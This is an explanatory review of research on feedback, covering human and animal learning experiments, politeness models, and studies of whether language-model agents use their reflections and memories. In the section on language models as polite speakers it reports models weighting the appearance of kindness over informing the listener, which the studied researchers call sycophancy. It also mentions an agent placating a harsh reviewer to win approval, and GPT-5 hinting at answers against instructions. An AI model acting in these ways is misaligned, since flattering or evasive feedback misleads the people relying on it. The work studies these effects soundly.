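The answers depended partly on how participants explained the teacher's behaviour. Among those who mentioned only ability, 15 thought she rated the blamed student higher and 4 the praised one. Among those who mentioned only how much she liked the students, 17 thought she rated the blamed student higher and 32 the praised one. So some people took the same praise as evidence of low ability and others took it as evidence of high ability, and they could not have told from its wording which reading was right.

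The effect has been found in lessons as well as in written stories. Kaspar and Stelz describe a 1981 study by Tacke and Linder that followed students over twelve lessons. Students whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions came to think better of their own memory, unlike students praised for the same answers.

A coding agent could reason in the same way. If it corrects a typo and the reviewer replies "Brilliant!", the reply may indicate that the reviewer expected the agent to fail, even though it adds no information about the typo.

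### Listeners who correct for kindness

People often praise bad work to spare someone's feelings, and a listener who knows this can allow for it. Suppose that half of all reviewers are honest, praising good work and criticising bad work, and the other half are kind and praise everything. Suppose also that half of all work is good. This gives four equally likely combinations, and three of them lead to praise:

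- good work with an honest reviewer
- good work with a kind reviewer
- bad work with a kind reviewer

After praise, there is therefore a two-thirds probability that the work is good, and the same probability that the reviewer is kind. Criticism comes only from an honest reviewer of bad work, so it reveals both the quality of the work and the type of reviewer.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Talking with tact*, turned this kind of reasoning into a model with five levels of quality and five words, from "terrible" to "amazing". The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes every word literally. A speaker whose true opinion of the work is s then chooses a word w with probability

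P(w | s, β) ∝ exp(λ · [β₁ · ln P₀(s | w) + β₂ · E₀(V | w)]).

P₀(s | w) is the probability the literal listener gives to the speaker's true opinion after hearing the word, so the first term rewards accuracy. E₀(V | w) is how much the listener would value, on average, the quality they infer from the word, so the second term rewards kindness. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms, and λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word.

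The real listener reasons backwards from the word with Bayes' rule,

P(s, β | w) ∝ P(w | s, β) · P(s) · P(β),

and so works out the quality of the work and the speaker's motives together.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 35 people short stories, such as one where Ann bakes a cake and asks Bob what he thinks of it. Participants learned whether Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and which word he used, then estimated his true opinion on a scale of five hearts. They inferred a lower opinion from praise when Bob wanted to be nice than when he wanted to be honest, but inferred the same opinion from "bad" in both cases. For honest and nice speakers, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the average estimates.

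The model failed when Bob wanted to be mean and called the cake amazing. Participants took this as sarcasm, which the model cannot represent, and concluded that he thought the cake was below average. As with the contrary evaluator, a positive word was a sign of something bad because of what participants knew about the speaker.

Criticism isn't always more trustworthy than praise, though. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added a third motive, the wish to appear honest, kind or both. In this version, a speaker who wants to appear honest favours blunt verdicts such as "terrible", because the listener can't attribute them to kindness. So a reviewer who wants to seem rigorous has a reason to be harsher than the work deserves, and a listener who suspects this should discount the harshness. A speaker who wants to appear both honest and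 kind prefers vaguer phrases such as "not amazing".

### Language models as polite speakers

In many experiments on feedback, a language model writes or rewords the critiques, so how models balance accuracy and kindness affects how informative the praise is. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured this balance by fitting the 2020 politeness model to the choices of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each language model read stories like the one about the cake, saw the speaker's true opinion rated from one to five stars, and chose from eight phrases, four of them negated. The researchers then estimated which weights on the speaker's goals best explained the choices.

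The estimated quantity φ runs from 0 for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for one who wants to seem purely informative. Without instructions about goals, φ was about 0.2 higher for models that reasoned before answering than for models that did not. Telling a model to be informative, or to make someone feel good, had a large effect on its choices, larger than the effect of giving people similar goals.

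When told to make someone feel good, all three model families shifted to a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and on making the listener feel good. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this pattern as a signature of sycophancy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the specific estimates may not hold for current ones.

Training also changed the relative weight that models placed on information. The researchers trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of feedback data. Data that emphasised following instructions, truthfulness and honesty led to more weight on information than data that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model seemed to matter more than the data, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training.

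These results suggest that when experimenters tell a model to "be encouraging" in its feedback, the instruction may change which answers the model praises as well as how warmly it praises them. An agent that knew about the instruction would have reason to discount the praise. But Murthy and colleagues studied models only as speakers, so their results don't show whether a model that receives praise from a kind reviewer would discount it.

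### What changes when an experimenter flips the valence

Suppose an experimenter takes the critique "The loop stops before the last item" and adds "Good effort" in one condition and "Careless work" in the other. The statement about the loop is the same in both, but an agent that models the reviewer gets different evidence about how serious the fault is.

For example, suppose the agent thinks half of all faults are serious, and this reviewer is harsh about 80% of serious faults and 20% of minor ones. The harsh version raises the probability of a serious fault from 50% to 80%, and the kind version lowers it to 20%. The agent might then sensibly rewrite the whole function after "Careless work" and change a single line after "Good effort". An agent that wanted approval might do the same to placate the harsh reviewer, so a reaction to the flip does not by itself show that the agent is using feedback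 as reward.

Switching a verdict between "right" and "wrong" changes the evidence more directly because it reverses what the agent is told about its answer. Any agent that trusts the evaluator should therefore respond differently to the two verdicts.

An experimenter can tell the agent that a coin flip chose the tone of the feedback, then ask it under each tone how likely the fault is to be serious. If the estimates match but the agent still rewrites more after the harsh version, a difference in beliefs about the fault is a less plausible explanation. It remains possible, because the estimate a model states may differ from whatever guides its next edit. The agent could also be imitating how people in its training text react to a scolding.

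The size of an agent's reaction can also mislead. With the honest and kind reviewers described above, praise raised the probability of good work from 0.5 to 0.67, while criticism lowered it to 0, a change three times as large. An agent that responds much more strongly to criticism than to praise may therefore have correctly judged that its reviewers are kind.

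## What did experiments on people and animals find?

Decades before language models existed, psychologists asked whether praise and blame change behaviour directly or by giving the learner information about which responses are correct. In experiments on people, rats and pigeons, they introduced many of the controls that studies of feedback to agents now need.

### Saying "right" and "wrong"

The dispute began with the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect. In the original version, as described in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947), an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The animal needs no belief about why the consequence came. Similarly, the weight update in COACH makes a praised action more likely whether or not the trainer is reliable.

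Thorndike tested the law on people with multiple-choice questions. In his most cited version, each question had one Spanish word and five English words, and the participant had to pick the translation. The experimenter said "Right" or "Wrong" after each choice. Thorndike counted how often people repeated a choice and compared that with the 20% expected from guessing. "Right" made people repeat the choice, but "Wrong" made little difference. He concluded that punishment barely weakens a response, and that merely giving an answer strengthens it more than "Wrong" weakens it.

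The conclusion depends on the 20% baseline, but people have favourite answers, so they do not spread their guesses evenly even without feedback. According to Postman, researchers who used the measured rate of repetition without feedback as the baseline found that "Wrong" weakened a choice about as much as "Right" strengthened it. Thorndike and his associates still found no such effect after allowing for favourites.

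*Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning* describes a later experiment in which half the people in each of four groups heard "right" or "wrong" after every choice and the other half heard nothing. Those who heard nothing became more likely to repeat their choices. People repeated choices most often after silence, less often but still above chance after "right", and at chance after "wrong".

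Gumaan's small language models also tended to repeat an action they had just tried, largely regardless of the verdict. Experiments on both people and models therefore need a condition in which the learner makes an attempt but receives no verdict.

Thorndike's two verdicts also differed in how much information they gave the learner. If all five translations seem equally likely, "Right" identifies the correct one and conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. "Wrong" rules out one translation and conveys log₂ (5/4), or about 0.3 bits. A perfect learner would still never repeat an answer it knew to be wrong, but a person with a long list to learn has more reason to remember one right answer than several wrong ones. When Dand equalised the number of right and wrong options, "Wrong" definitely weakened the answers it followed. This result fits the difference in information, but it fits equally well with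 Postman's explanation that a single right answer stands out against a long run of wrong ones.

The same imbalance between "pass" and "fail" can make a coding agent react more strongly to one verdict than the other, regardless of its goals.

### Shocks for correct choices

In most experiments on punishment, only errors led to a shock, so discomfort and the news of a mistake always came together. Tolman, Hall and Bretnall separated them in 1932 by adding an electric shock to a sound that already marked the response. Adding the shock after correct responses did not slow learning significantly, and adding it after errors slowed learning. If discomfort weakened whatever it followed, the shock should have slowed learning in the first case and sped it up in the second.

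They called their paper a disproof of the law of effect. They thought that the sound and the shock both drew attention to a response, and that attention to correct responses helps more than attention to errors. A violent stimulus can also disrupt learning, which would explain why shocks after errors did harm. The psychologist Goodenough criticised the statistics, but Postman reports that later experiments tended to confirm the findings.

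Muenzinger obtained a similar result with rats in a maze. In his first experiment, from 1934, shocks after correct choices helped learning as much as shocks after errors did. When he repeated the experiment, shocks after errors helped less than shocks after correct choices.

However, a signal of correctness cannot fully explain Muenzinger's results. In a further experiment, he shocked rats after both correct and incorrect choices, so the shock no longer indicated which choice was correct. These rats learned more efficiently than rats shocked after only correct or only incorrect choices. Shocks before the choice slowed learning. Muenzinger noticed that rats paused after a shock, which gave them more time to take in the cues around them. An enforced delay or a gap in the path worked the same way.

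A verdict might help an agent only by making it pause in this way. An experimenter can test this by adding a condition that asks the agent to recheck its answer without telling it whether the answer was right. If that request helps as much as "wrong" does, the verdict itself may have contributed little.

### "Right" without the information

Wallach and Henle took the opposite approach to Tolman's group by keeping the approving word and removing its usefulness. Their participants matched words with numbers, as in many of Thorndike's experiments, but believed they were in a study of extrasensory perception. Wallach and Henle told them that an answer called right on one trial might or might not be right on the next.

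While the correct answers varied at random, people repeated answers called "right" no more often than answers called "wrong". When new instructions told them that the correct answers would no longer vary at random, they repeated many more of the answers called "right". The word and its timing were the same in both cases, and only its value as evidence about the next trial had changed.

This is among the clearest results in favour of the information account. But Postman points out that being right about an arbitrary pairing doesn't reflect a person's intelligence, so people may not have enjoyed hearing "right" or minded hearing "wrong". The experiment shows that the word did not strengthen answers automatically, but not how people would have treated praise they wanted.

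Thorndike's best counterargument was what he called the spread of effect. In a long series of answers, people repeated the rewarded answer and also the wrong answers just before and after it, although hearing "Right" gave them no reason to repeat the wrong ones. He thought the reward strengthened nearby answers automatically, as sunlight acts on plants. Jenkins and Sheffield later found that people repeated the neighbouring errors only when they also repeated the rewarded answer. People tend to guess in habitual sequences, so repeating one answer can lead them to repeat its neighbours. This explains at least part of the effect, though some automatic strengthening may remain.

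In 1947, Postman considered the dispute unresolved because nobody could prove that a reward had conveyed no information. People repeated an answer more often after a supposedly neutral click than after "Wrong", and Thorndike's group suggested that they had taken the click as approval. Buchwald and Estes later argued that "right" and "wrong" act as information.

A retry prompt is the counterpart of the click. An experimenter may intend "Please continue" as a neutral message, but an agent that usually gets messages from its user only after a mistake could reasonably read it as "wrong". Researchers can check for this by asking the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely its last answer is to be correct.

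### The same rewards without the contingency

Wallach and Henle changed what people believed about the verdicts. Researchers can't do this with rats, so in animal studies they usually change the contingency, the degree to which a consequence depends on what the learner does.

Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, explains how to separate what punishment teaches from the fear it causes. If rats press a lever less often after being shocked, they may have learned that pressing brings shocks, or they may be so frightened that they do less of everything. To tell which, the experimenter gives other rats the same shocks regardless of when they press. In a 1944 experiment, Estes shocked rats roughly every 30 seconds but never during or just after a press, and these shocks had the same effect as shocks that depended on pressing. In most of the experiments Church reviewed,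 however, shocks suppressed a response more when they depended on it.

The yoked control makes the comparison stricter by pairing learners at random. One learner's behaviour determines when a reward or punishment arrives, and its partner receives the same thing at the same moment, regardless of what the partner is doing. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes one such experiment, which used shocks to the leg. "Master" rats could control the shocks, yoked rats received the same shocks without control, and a third group received none. The experimenters then tested every rat with shocks it could control. The former masters learned faster than the rats that had not been shocked before, while the yoked rats failed to learn.

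In an influential 1964 criticism of this design, Church argued that random differences between individuals can produce a systematic difference between the two groups even when contingency has no effect.

For example, suppose that every rat would normally press a lever 20 times. Each shock makes a sensitive rat press one time fewer, whether or not the rat caused the shock, and has no effect on an insensitive rat. The master receives one shock per press. A sensitive master therefore settles at 10 presses and 10 shocks, and an insensitive one at 20 of each. Random pairing gives four equally common combinations:

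| Master | Yoked partner | Shocks to each | Master's presses | Partner's presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Average** | | **15** | **15** | **12.5** |

The masters press more often, even though contingency has no effect on any rat. The gap arises because a sensitive master limits its own shocks, while a sensitive partner receives however many shocks its master's behavior produces. Testing more pairs would measure this misleading gap more precisely but would not remove it. Moment-to-moment variation within one individual can cause a similar bias.

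In the leg-shock experiment, the researchers adjusted the shock intensity during the final test so that it produced an equally strong reflex in every rat. This made the test fairer, but it could not undo any mismatch between the rats' sensitivity and the number of shocks they had received in training.

Yoking can also remove more than the experimenter intended. In some experiments, one group of pigeons receives food only for varying its behaviour, while yoked pigeons receive food at the same times however they behave. The first group's repetitions go unrewarded, and withholding reward is known to increase variation by itself. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* argues that the yoked group controls for delayed and occasional rewards but not for the effect of leaving repetitions unrewarded.

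The opposite problem occurs when the partner receives something useful by accident. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* discusses yoking in a learning game, where one player gets help suited to their needs and a partner gets the same help. If the two players happen to need the same thing, the help will suit both, and the experiment will understate the value of adapting help to the player.

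### Scores and praise for written work

Feedback on schoolwork is closer to what an agent receives, since it can combine a grade, an explanation and a tone. In 1988, Butler compared comments, grades and both together. In 2009, Lipnevich and Smith tested every combination of detailed comments, grades and praise, a design that can show whether a grade changes how learners use the comments.

In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) used such a design with 137 people recruited online. Each wrote a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media. A few days later, they received a harsh critique of their letter, written by GPT-4 and 150 to 200 words long. About half also saw a positive summary of roughly 50 words at the end. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned each letter a score of 2 or 4 out of 5. Participants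 then revised their letters.

The summary improved people's opinions of the feedback. They rated its fairness at 6.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.45 without the summary, and also thought more highly of their own revisions. But the summary had no significant effect on how much they revised their letters or on the quality of the result. People revised more after a low score than after a high one. On a measure where 1 means identical wording, the new letters had an average similarity to the originals of 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one.

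Two raters who did not know the purpose of the study marked the revised letters out of 20. The four groups averaged between 12.87 and 13.45, with no significant differences. But individual marks varied by about 3 points around these averages, so a study of this size would miss a true difference of one point about half the time. The result makes a large effect on quality unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

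Participants may have done the extra revision because the scores told them about faults in their work, not because they felt blamed. They did not know that the scores were random, so to them 2 out of 5 was evidence of serious faults. Yang and colleagues draw on Kluger and DeNisi's idea that people make more effort when feedback shows a gap between their work and a standard. That explanation involves both information about the gap and a motive to close it. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis also found that a considerable share of the feedback interventions it examined lowered performance, so feedback cannot be assumed to help.

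The positive summary also changed more than the tone. In the example Yang and colleagues print, it calls the letter a promising foundation, then advises the writer to address the hiring manager and give concrete examples of success. A reader of both texts gets much of the advice twice, the second time in a more constructive form. If the revisions had improved, the experiment could not have shown whether praise or repetition was responsible.

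Praise can also displace information. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of feedback, based on some of the dimensions that Borges and colleagues had proposed, on 321 Japanese high school students. GPT-5 wrote the messages in advance for every answer option of seven biology questions. After a wrong first answer, between 46.9% and 64.2% of second attempts were correct, depending on the kind of feedback. Students did best with the plain version, which gave a verdict and a standard explanation, and significantly worse with the version that added praise.

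But over half of the praising messages contained no concrete guidance on what to correct. The students may have done worse because GPT-5 left out guidance to make room for the encouragement. Their odds of agreeing that the feedback was trustworthy were also 42% lower for the praising version than for the plain one. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that praise increased perceived fairness, perhaps because they added it to the original critique and left the critique intact.

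Furuhashi and colleagues also checked whether any messages gave the answer away. GPT-5 had instructions not to reveal it, but 29 of the 222 messages hinted at it. Of those, 18 were of the two kinds that offered revision steps or covered every step of the reasoning. The researchers excluded all 29 from the main analysis. Otherwise, a detailed explanation could have seemed to teach better when it had only given away the answer.

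### From human learners to language models

Experiments on language models can avoid the bias that Church found in yoked pairs. Unlike with a rat or a student, the experimenter can save an agent's entire history up to the moment of feedback and continue from there many times, changing only the message.

Yoking two separate runs of one model would bring the bias back, even though both runs use the same weights. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run may need two hints and another ten. If the first run succeeds after two hints and then stops receiving them, its partner also gets only two, whether or not it needs more. A shock is the same whichever rat receives it, and yoking bare praise changes only its contingency. Yoking a critique can also make it false, because "the loop stops before the last item" may be true of the first run's program but not of its partner's.

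The psychological explanations are harder to apply to language models than the experimental controls are. One of Yang and colleagues' participants felt attacked by the critique and changed little because they had lost interest in the task. Others wanted to improve their writing for real job applications. If a language model makes fewer changes after harsh feedback, we can't conclude from these reports that it is discouraged. A longer revision doesn't show greater effort either. A person can give up, but the software around an agent often sets how many attempts it makes.

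People and agents also differ in memory. Wallach and Henle suspected that Thorndike's participants repeated wrong answers partly because they had too many to remember. An agent whose prompt contains its earlier attempts has an exact record of them, so when it repeats an error, it is more likely to have failed to use the record than to have forgotten.

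## Do agents use what their reflections say?

An agent with an exact record of its failures can still repeat them, so many systems have the agent write a reflection, which is a critique of its own attempt that it reads before the next one. Agents that write reflections often outperform agents that don't, perhaps because they act on the lessons they wrote down. But the gain could also come from the extra attempt, the extra text or a general reminder to take care.

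### The reflection loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described an influential version of the loop:

1. The agent attempts the task, which leaves a record of its actions and observations.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often with only a pass or a fail. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a grader that knows the answer, a simple rule or another call to a language model.
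3. A language model reads the record, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection.
4. The software stores the reflection in a memory, which usually holds the latest one to three, and the agent starts again with that memory in its prompt.

The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in training methods such as Experiential Reinforcement Learning.

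In one example, an agent in a text-based household game had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent noted in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. It did so on the second attempt and finished in three actions.

The model writes a reflection like this using only the task, the attempt and the verdict, so a perfect reasoner that still had all three would learn nothing from it. A real agent can benefit if the software has cleared the failed attempt from the prompt, as it did in the household game, where only the reflection preserved the lamp's location. A reflection can also help when the attempt is still in the prompt, if the model doesn't work out why the attempt failed until it has to write out the cause. In that case, letting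 the model reason for longer might help as much.

### What each control changes

Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty `total` function reflects: "I stopped the loop too early, so I should run it over the whole list." An experimenter could replace this reflection in several ways.

| Control | What the agent reads instead | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | Nothing | The task and the verdict |
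| Generic | "I made a mistake, so I should check my code more carefully." | The self-criticism and the call to improve |
| Swapped from another problem | "I forgot leap years, so I should recount the days in February." | The self-criticism, the style and the level of detail |
| Irrelevant | "Paintings can express emotion." | The presence of some text |
| Corrupted | "I stopped the ### too early, so I should ### it over the whole list." | Part of the wording |

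Swapping is the most useful of these for separating information from blame. The leap-year reflection contains much the same admission of a mistake as the original, so if the agent does better with the original, the blame is unlikely to be the reason.

However, a swapped reflection can also do harm. Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks with its own reflection, 62% with a generic one, 60% with none and 55% with a swapped one. Removing the reflection lowers the success rate by 10 points, and a generic one recovers 2 of them. Swapping lowers it by 15 points, but 5 of those come from the misleading lesson. The experimenter needs the condition without a reflection to separate the loss of good advice from the harm of bad advice. The harm is also evidence that the agent uses its reflections, because an agent that ignored them would do equally well with any of them.

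### Early removal tests

Shinn and colleagues tested the parts of their loop with GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The agent wrote its own tests, ran its program against them and reflected on any failures.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was right, so it kept editing and broke some programs that worked. Without reflections, the tests still caught errors, but the agent's repairs didn't address them. Shinn and colleagues concluded that trial and error without reflection is ineffective on hard programming tasks.

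Each 8-point gap is a difference of only four problems, which could easily be due to chance. The conclusion also fits newer models poorly, since verdicts alone helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Yen and colleagues' programming tests.

Two other comparisons in *Reflexion* have better controls. On questions about Wikipedia articles, one version of the agent saw its last attempt and another saw the attempt plus a reflection on it. The reflection added 8 percentage points to accuracy, so seeing the old attempt can't explain the whole gain. In the household game, agents with and without reflections both started over whenever a simple rule detected that they were stuck. Those with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, while those without stopped improving after six or seven trials, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

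The method didn't always help. In an online shopping test, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. A weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of a set of Python problems with or without the method.

In *Self-Refine* (2023), a language model criticises its own draft, revises it and repeats. Madaan and others compared specific feedback with generic feedback. In a task on making programs faster, the model scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none, though it could still revise repeatedly. Generic feedback accounted for 1.2 of the 2.7 points that specific feedback added. In a task on inventing acronyms, the score fell from 56.4 to 48.0 without actionable feedback, so specific content mattered more there.

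Renze and Guven, in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), varied how much information a reflection contained. One agent learned only that its answer was wrong. Others also wrote keywords for their errors, general advice, an explanation of the error, instructions for solving the problem or a full solution. Another agent combined all six kinds of information, and one had the correct answer in its reflection.

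All of these agents had reason to think that their first answer was wrong, so the verdict could not easily explain a difference between the agent that only retried and the one that explained its error. But the more detailed reflections gave the model more opportunity to do the task before answering again. A model that writes a full solution as its reflection has already made its second attempt. The agent given the correct answer provides a ceiling, since it can get a question wrong only by failing to use information in the prompt.

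### Shuffled critiques

Shuffling real critiques between items is a more direct test of whether their content matters. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this in a study of lie detection, using 102 conversations between players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. GPT-3 guessed which messages were lies, then GPT-4 critiqued each guess without access to the answers and revised it. These critiques weren't quite reflections, because they were of another model's work, but the control works the same way.

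Banerjee and colleagues scored the results with lying-F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that were lies with the share of lies that the model flagged. With matched critiques, the revised guesses scored 39% higher than GPT-4's unaided answers. When the researchers shuffled the critiques at random, performance dropped significantly.

The shuffled critiques came from the same model and had the same mix of lengths and tones, so the drop is good evidence that GPT-4 used what the critiques said. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 used them as comments on the first guess. The critiques often suggested lies that GPT-3 had missed, and in one example GPT-4 correctly added message 0 to GPT-3's list. The revising model could have improved by copying these suggestions. After shuffling, a remark about "message 0" would refer to an unrelated message in another conversation, so some of the drop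 probably came from bad advice.

In another condition, the revising model read only the words "No feedback." Its answers were slightly better than GPT-3's first guesses, but not significantly. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the small gain to asking again. But the revising model was GPT-4, and the switch from GPT-3 could account for a gain of this size, even though the two models' unaided answers were about equally good.

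### Complete records and short lessons

Some agents carry lessons from one task to the next. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents depend on what their memories contain, across 13 language models, four agent frameworks and nine benchmarks.

The study separates raw experience (complete records of successful attempts at similar tasks) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from successes and failures). A condensed lesson resembles a reflection, except that the agent reads it before a new task. The frameworks ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give an agent both records and lessons, G-Memory gives both to a team of agents, and ReasoningBank gives only lessons.

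Zhao and colleagues altered one type of memory at a time, either the records or the lessons. They emptied the records but kept the heading, shuffled the steps within each record, or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, corrupted some of the words, replaced the lessons with statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with meaningless symbols.

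Altering the records usually did far more damage than altering the lessons. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

| Framework and model | Benchmark | Memory unchanged | Records altered | Lessons altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | Household tasks | 78.4 | 47.8 (unrelated records) | 77.6 (symbols) |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2 | Household tasks | 75.4 | 47.0 (shuffled steps) | Small or inconsistent changes |
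| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wikipedia questions | 53 | Larger changes than for lessons | 47 to 56 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | Musique (multi-step questions) | 48 | 43 to 47 | 44 to 47 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-step questions) | 62 | 63 to 65 | 63 to 65 |

The records might have distracted the agents from the lessons, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which gives agents only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models behaved similarly. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on the lessons' content. Removing the lessons without also testing replacements would have suggested that the agents were learning from them.

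Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents responded to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The heading may also have contributed. In their ExpeL example, the agent reads in the heading that it has experience of a similar task and should use it, which could make the agent more careful even if nothing useful follows. This doesn't mean that the agents were seeking approval, because strings of symbols contain no praise or blame.

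Many models show the difference between records and lessons, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the printed example of an unrelated record, a question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father is followed by searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes". An agent could learn bad habits from a record like that, so the replacement may lower performance by more than the original record had raised it. By contrast, the printed example of a corrupted lesson leaves most of the advice readable, so an agent could follow it and do just as well.

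Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by whether the agent's behaviour changes, but they mostly compare success rates, which can also miss effects. If the real lessons turn ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate will be the same as with symbols, even though the agent followed the lessons in twenty tasks. Comparing the results task by task would reveal this if the experimenter ran each task several times to allow for chance.

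### Why the lessons had little effect

In one of the study's examples, an agent failed a task because it followed a lesson. A customer asked how much of a refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. One of the agent's lessons was to avoid opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so it reported the visible total, and the evaluator marked the answer as a failure. Without the lessons, the agent opened the order, checked the shipping fee and passed.

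Zhao and colleagues looked for more cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted the failures by whether the lessons distracted the agent from its goal, the agent relied on assumptions that didn't fit the current page, or it jumped to a conclusion without checking. For Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mix varied more, and half of the failures on map tasks came from jumping to a conclusion. The researchers infer that many lessons are too vague or too poorly matched to the task to help. However, better-written lessons may not be enough, because larger Qwen3 models, which wrote their own lessons under ExpeL, were no more sensitive to changes in them than smaller ones.

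A second explanation is that models give lessons too little weight. The researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly the model's output depended on each part of the prompt. Gradients indicate how much a small change in the input would change the output. In Qwen3 models, the lessons scored low in every layer, the records moderately, and the current attempt dominated the later layers.

But they took this measurement just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's first actions, the record of the current attempt would already include some of that lesson's influence. The low scores therefore support the claim that agents neglect their lessons late in a task, but are less informative about the beginning.

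The third explanation is that some tasks don't require outside help. On the two sets of multi-step questions in the table, changing either type of memory made little difference, presumably because the model had already learned many of the relevant facts in training.

### When the content is specific

If vague lessons and prior knowledge are the main obstacles, agents should respond more to memories that contain specific facts they lack. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested GPT-4.1 on 87 questions about long conversations, often about when something had happened. With no memory of the conversation, the model answered only 3.4% correctly.

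For each candidate memory, the method compares the score of the answer with the memory, without it, and with an altered version of it:

Utility = score with the memory − score without it

Stability = score with the memory − score with the altered version

On a scale from 0 to 1, useful memories had an average utility of +0.307, irrelevant ones −0.009 and harmful ones −0.033. The model benefited from relevant facts and largely disregarded irrelevant ones. The harm from misleading memories may look small partly because the model failed most questions even without them.

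Altering useful memories barely lowered the scores, with an average stability of only +0.027. Srivastava treats stability under alteration as a sign that a memory is reliable, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat a similar lack of response as a sign that the agent isn't using the content. A good reader would produce a stable score if the altered version still contained the key date, but a stable score after the date has been removed suggests that the model never used it. The calculation also requires the correct answers, and the system could see which memories were labelled harmful, so an agent couldn't use it in this form on a question nobody has answered.

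*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is a system designed to make lessons more specific. An agent attempts the same task eight times, and another language model, acting as a judge, diagnoses each attempt. The system writes reflections on the attempts that failed and those that succeeded for the wrong reasons. It then compares the attempts, draws a lesson from them, states when the lesson applies, and checks it against the lessons already in memory.

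The researchers removed parts of the system and tested the rest with GPT-5.6 Sol on website tasks (WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

| Version | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.20% | 81.50% |
| Reflections without combined lessons | 66.50% | 83.80% |
| Combined lessons without explicit reflections | 68.70% | 85.63% |
| Full system | 72.90% | 88.50% |

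Without explicit reflections, the system kept a little over half of its gain on both benchmarks. But it still built its lessons from the judge's diagnoses and the full records of the attempts, so the comparison measures what an extra written analysis adds to information the system already has. It doesn't isolate the effect of that analysis's content, because removing the reflections also removes text and a step of computation.

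*Bridging the Evidence-to-Execution Gap* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar removal test with an agent that designs antimicrobial peptides. The quality of the agent's search fell by 14.1% without its reflections, and by 15.2% when it kept its reflections but lost the details of past actions and results. Both losses were smaller than the normal variation between runs of the full system, so they are only weak evidence that either part matters.

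Other variants of Hippo provide better evidence that the content of lessons matters. When the system summarised each attempt separately and never deleted a lesson, it solved 61.30% of the WebArena tasks. When it repeatedly rewrote its lessons, it solved 54.57%, almost ten percentage points less than with no memory. All of these versions gave the agent lessons to read, so the presence of a memory can't by itself explain why one version helped and others did harm. But the lessons may also have differed in number and length, which prevents a clean comparison.

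Song and colleagues also replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels. Success rates fell by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website. Some labels were misleading because an answer such as "N/A" could count as correct after an incomplete search. The system then stored the failed search as an example of success, and the agent repeated the mistake.

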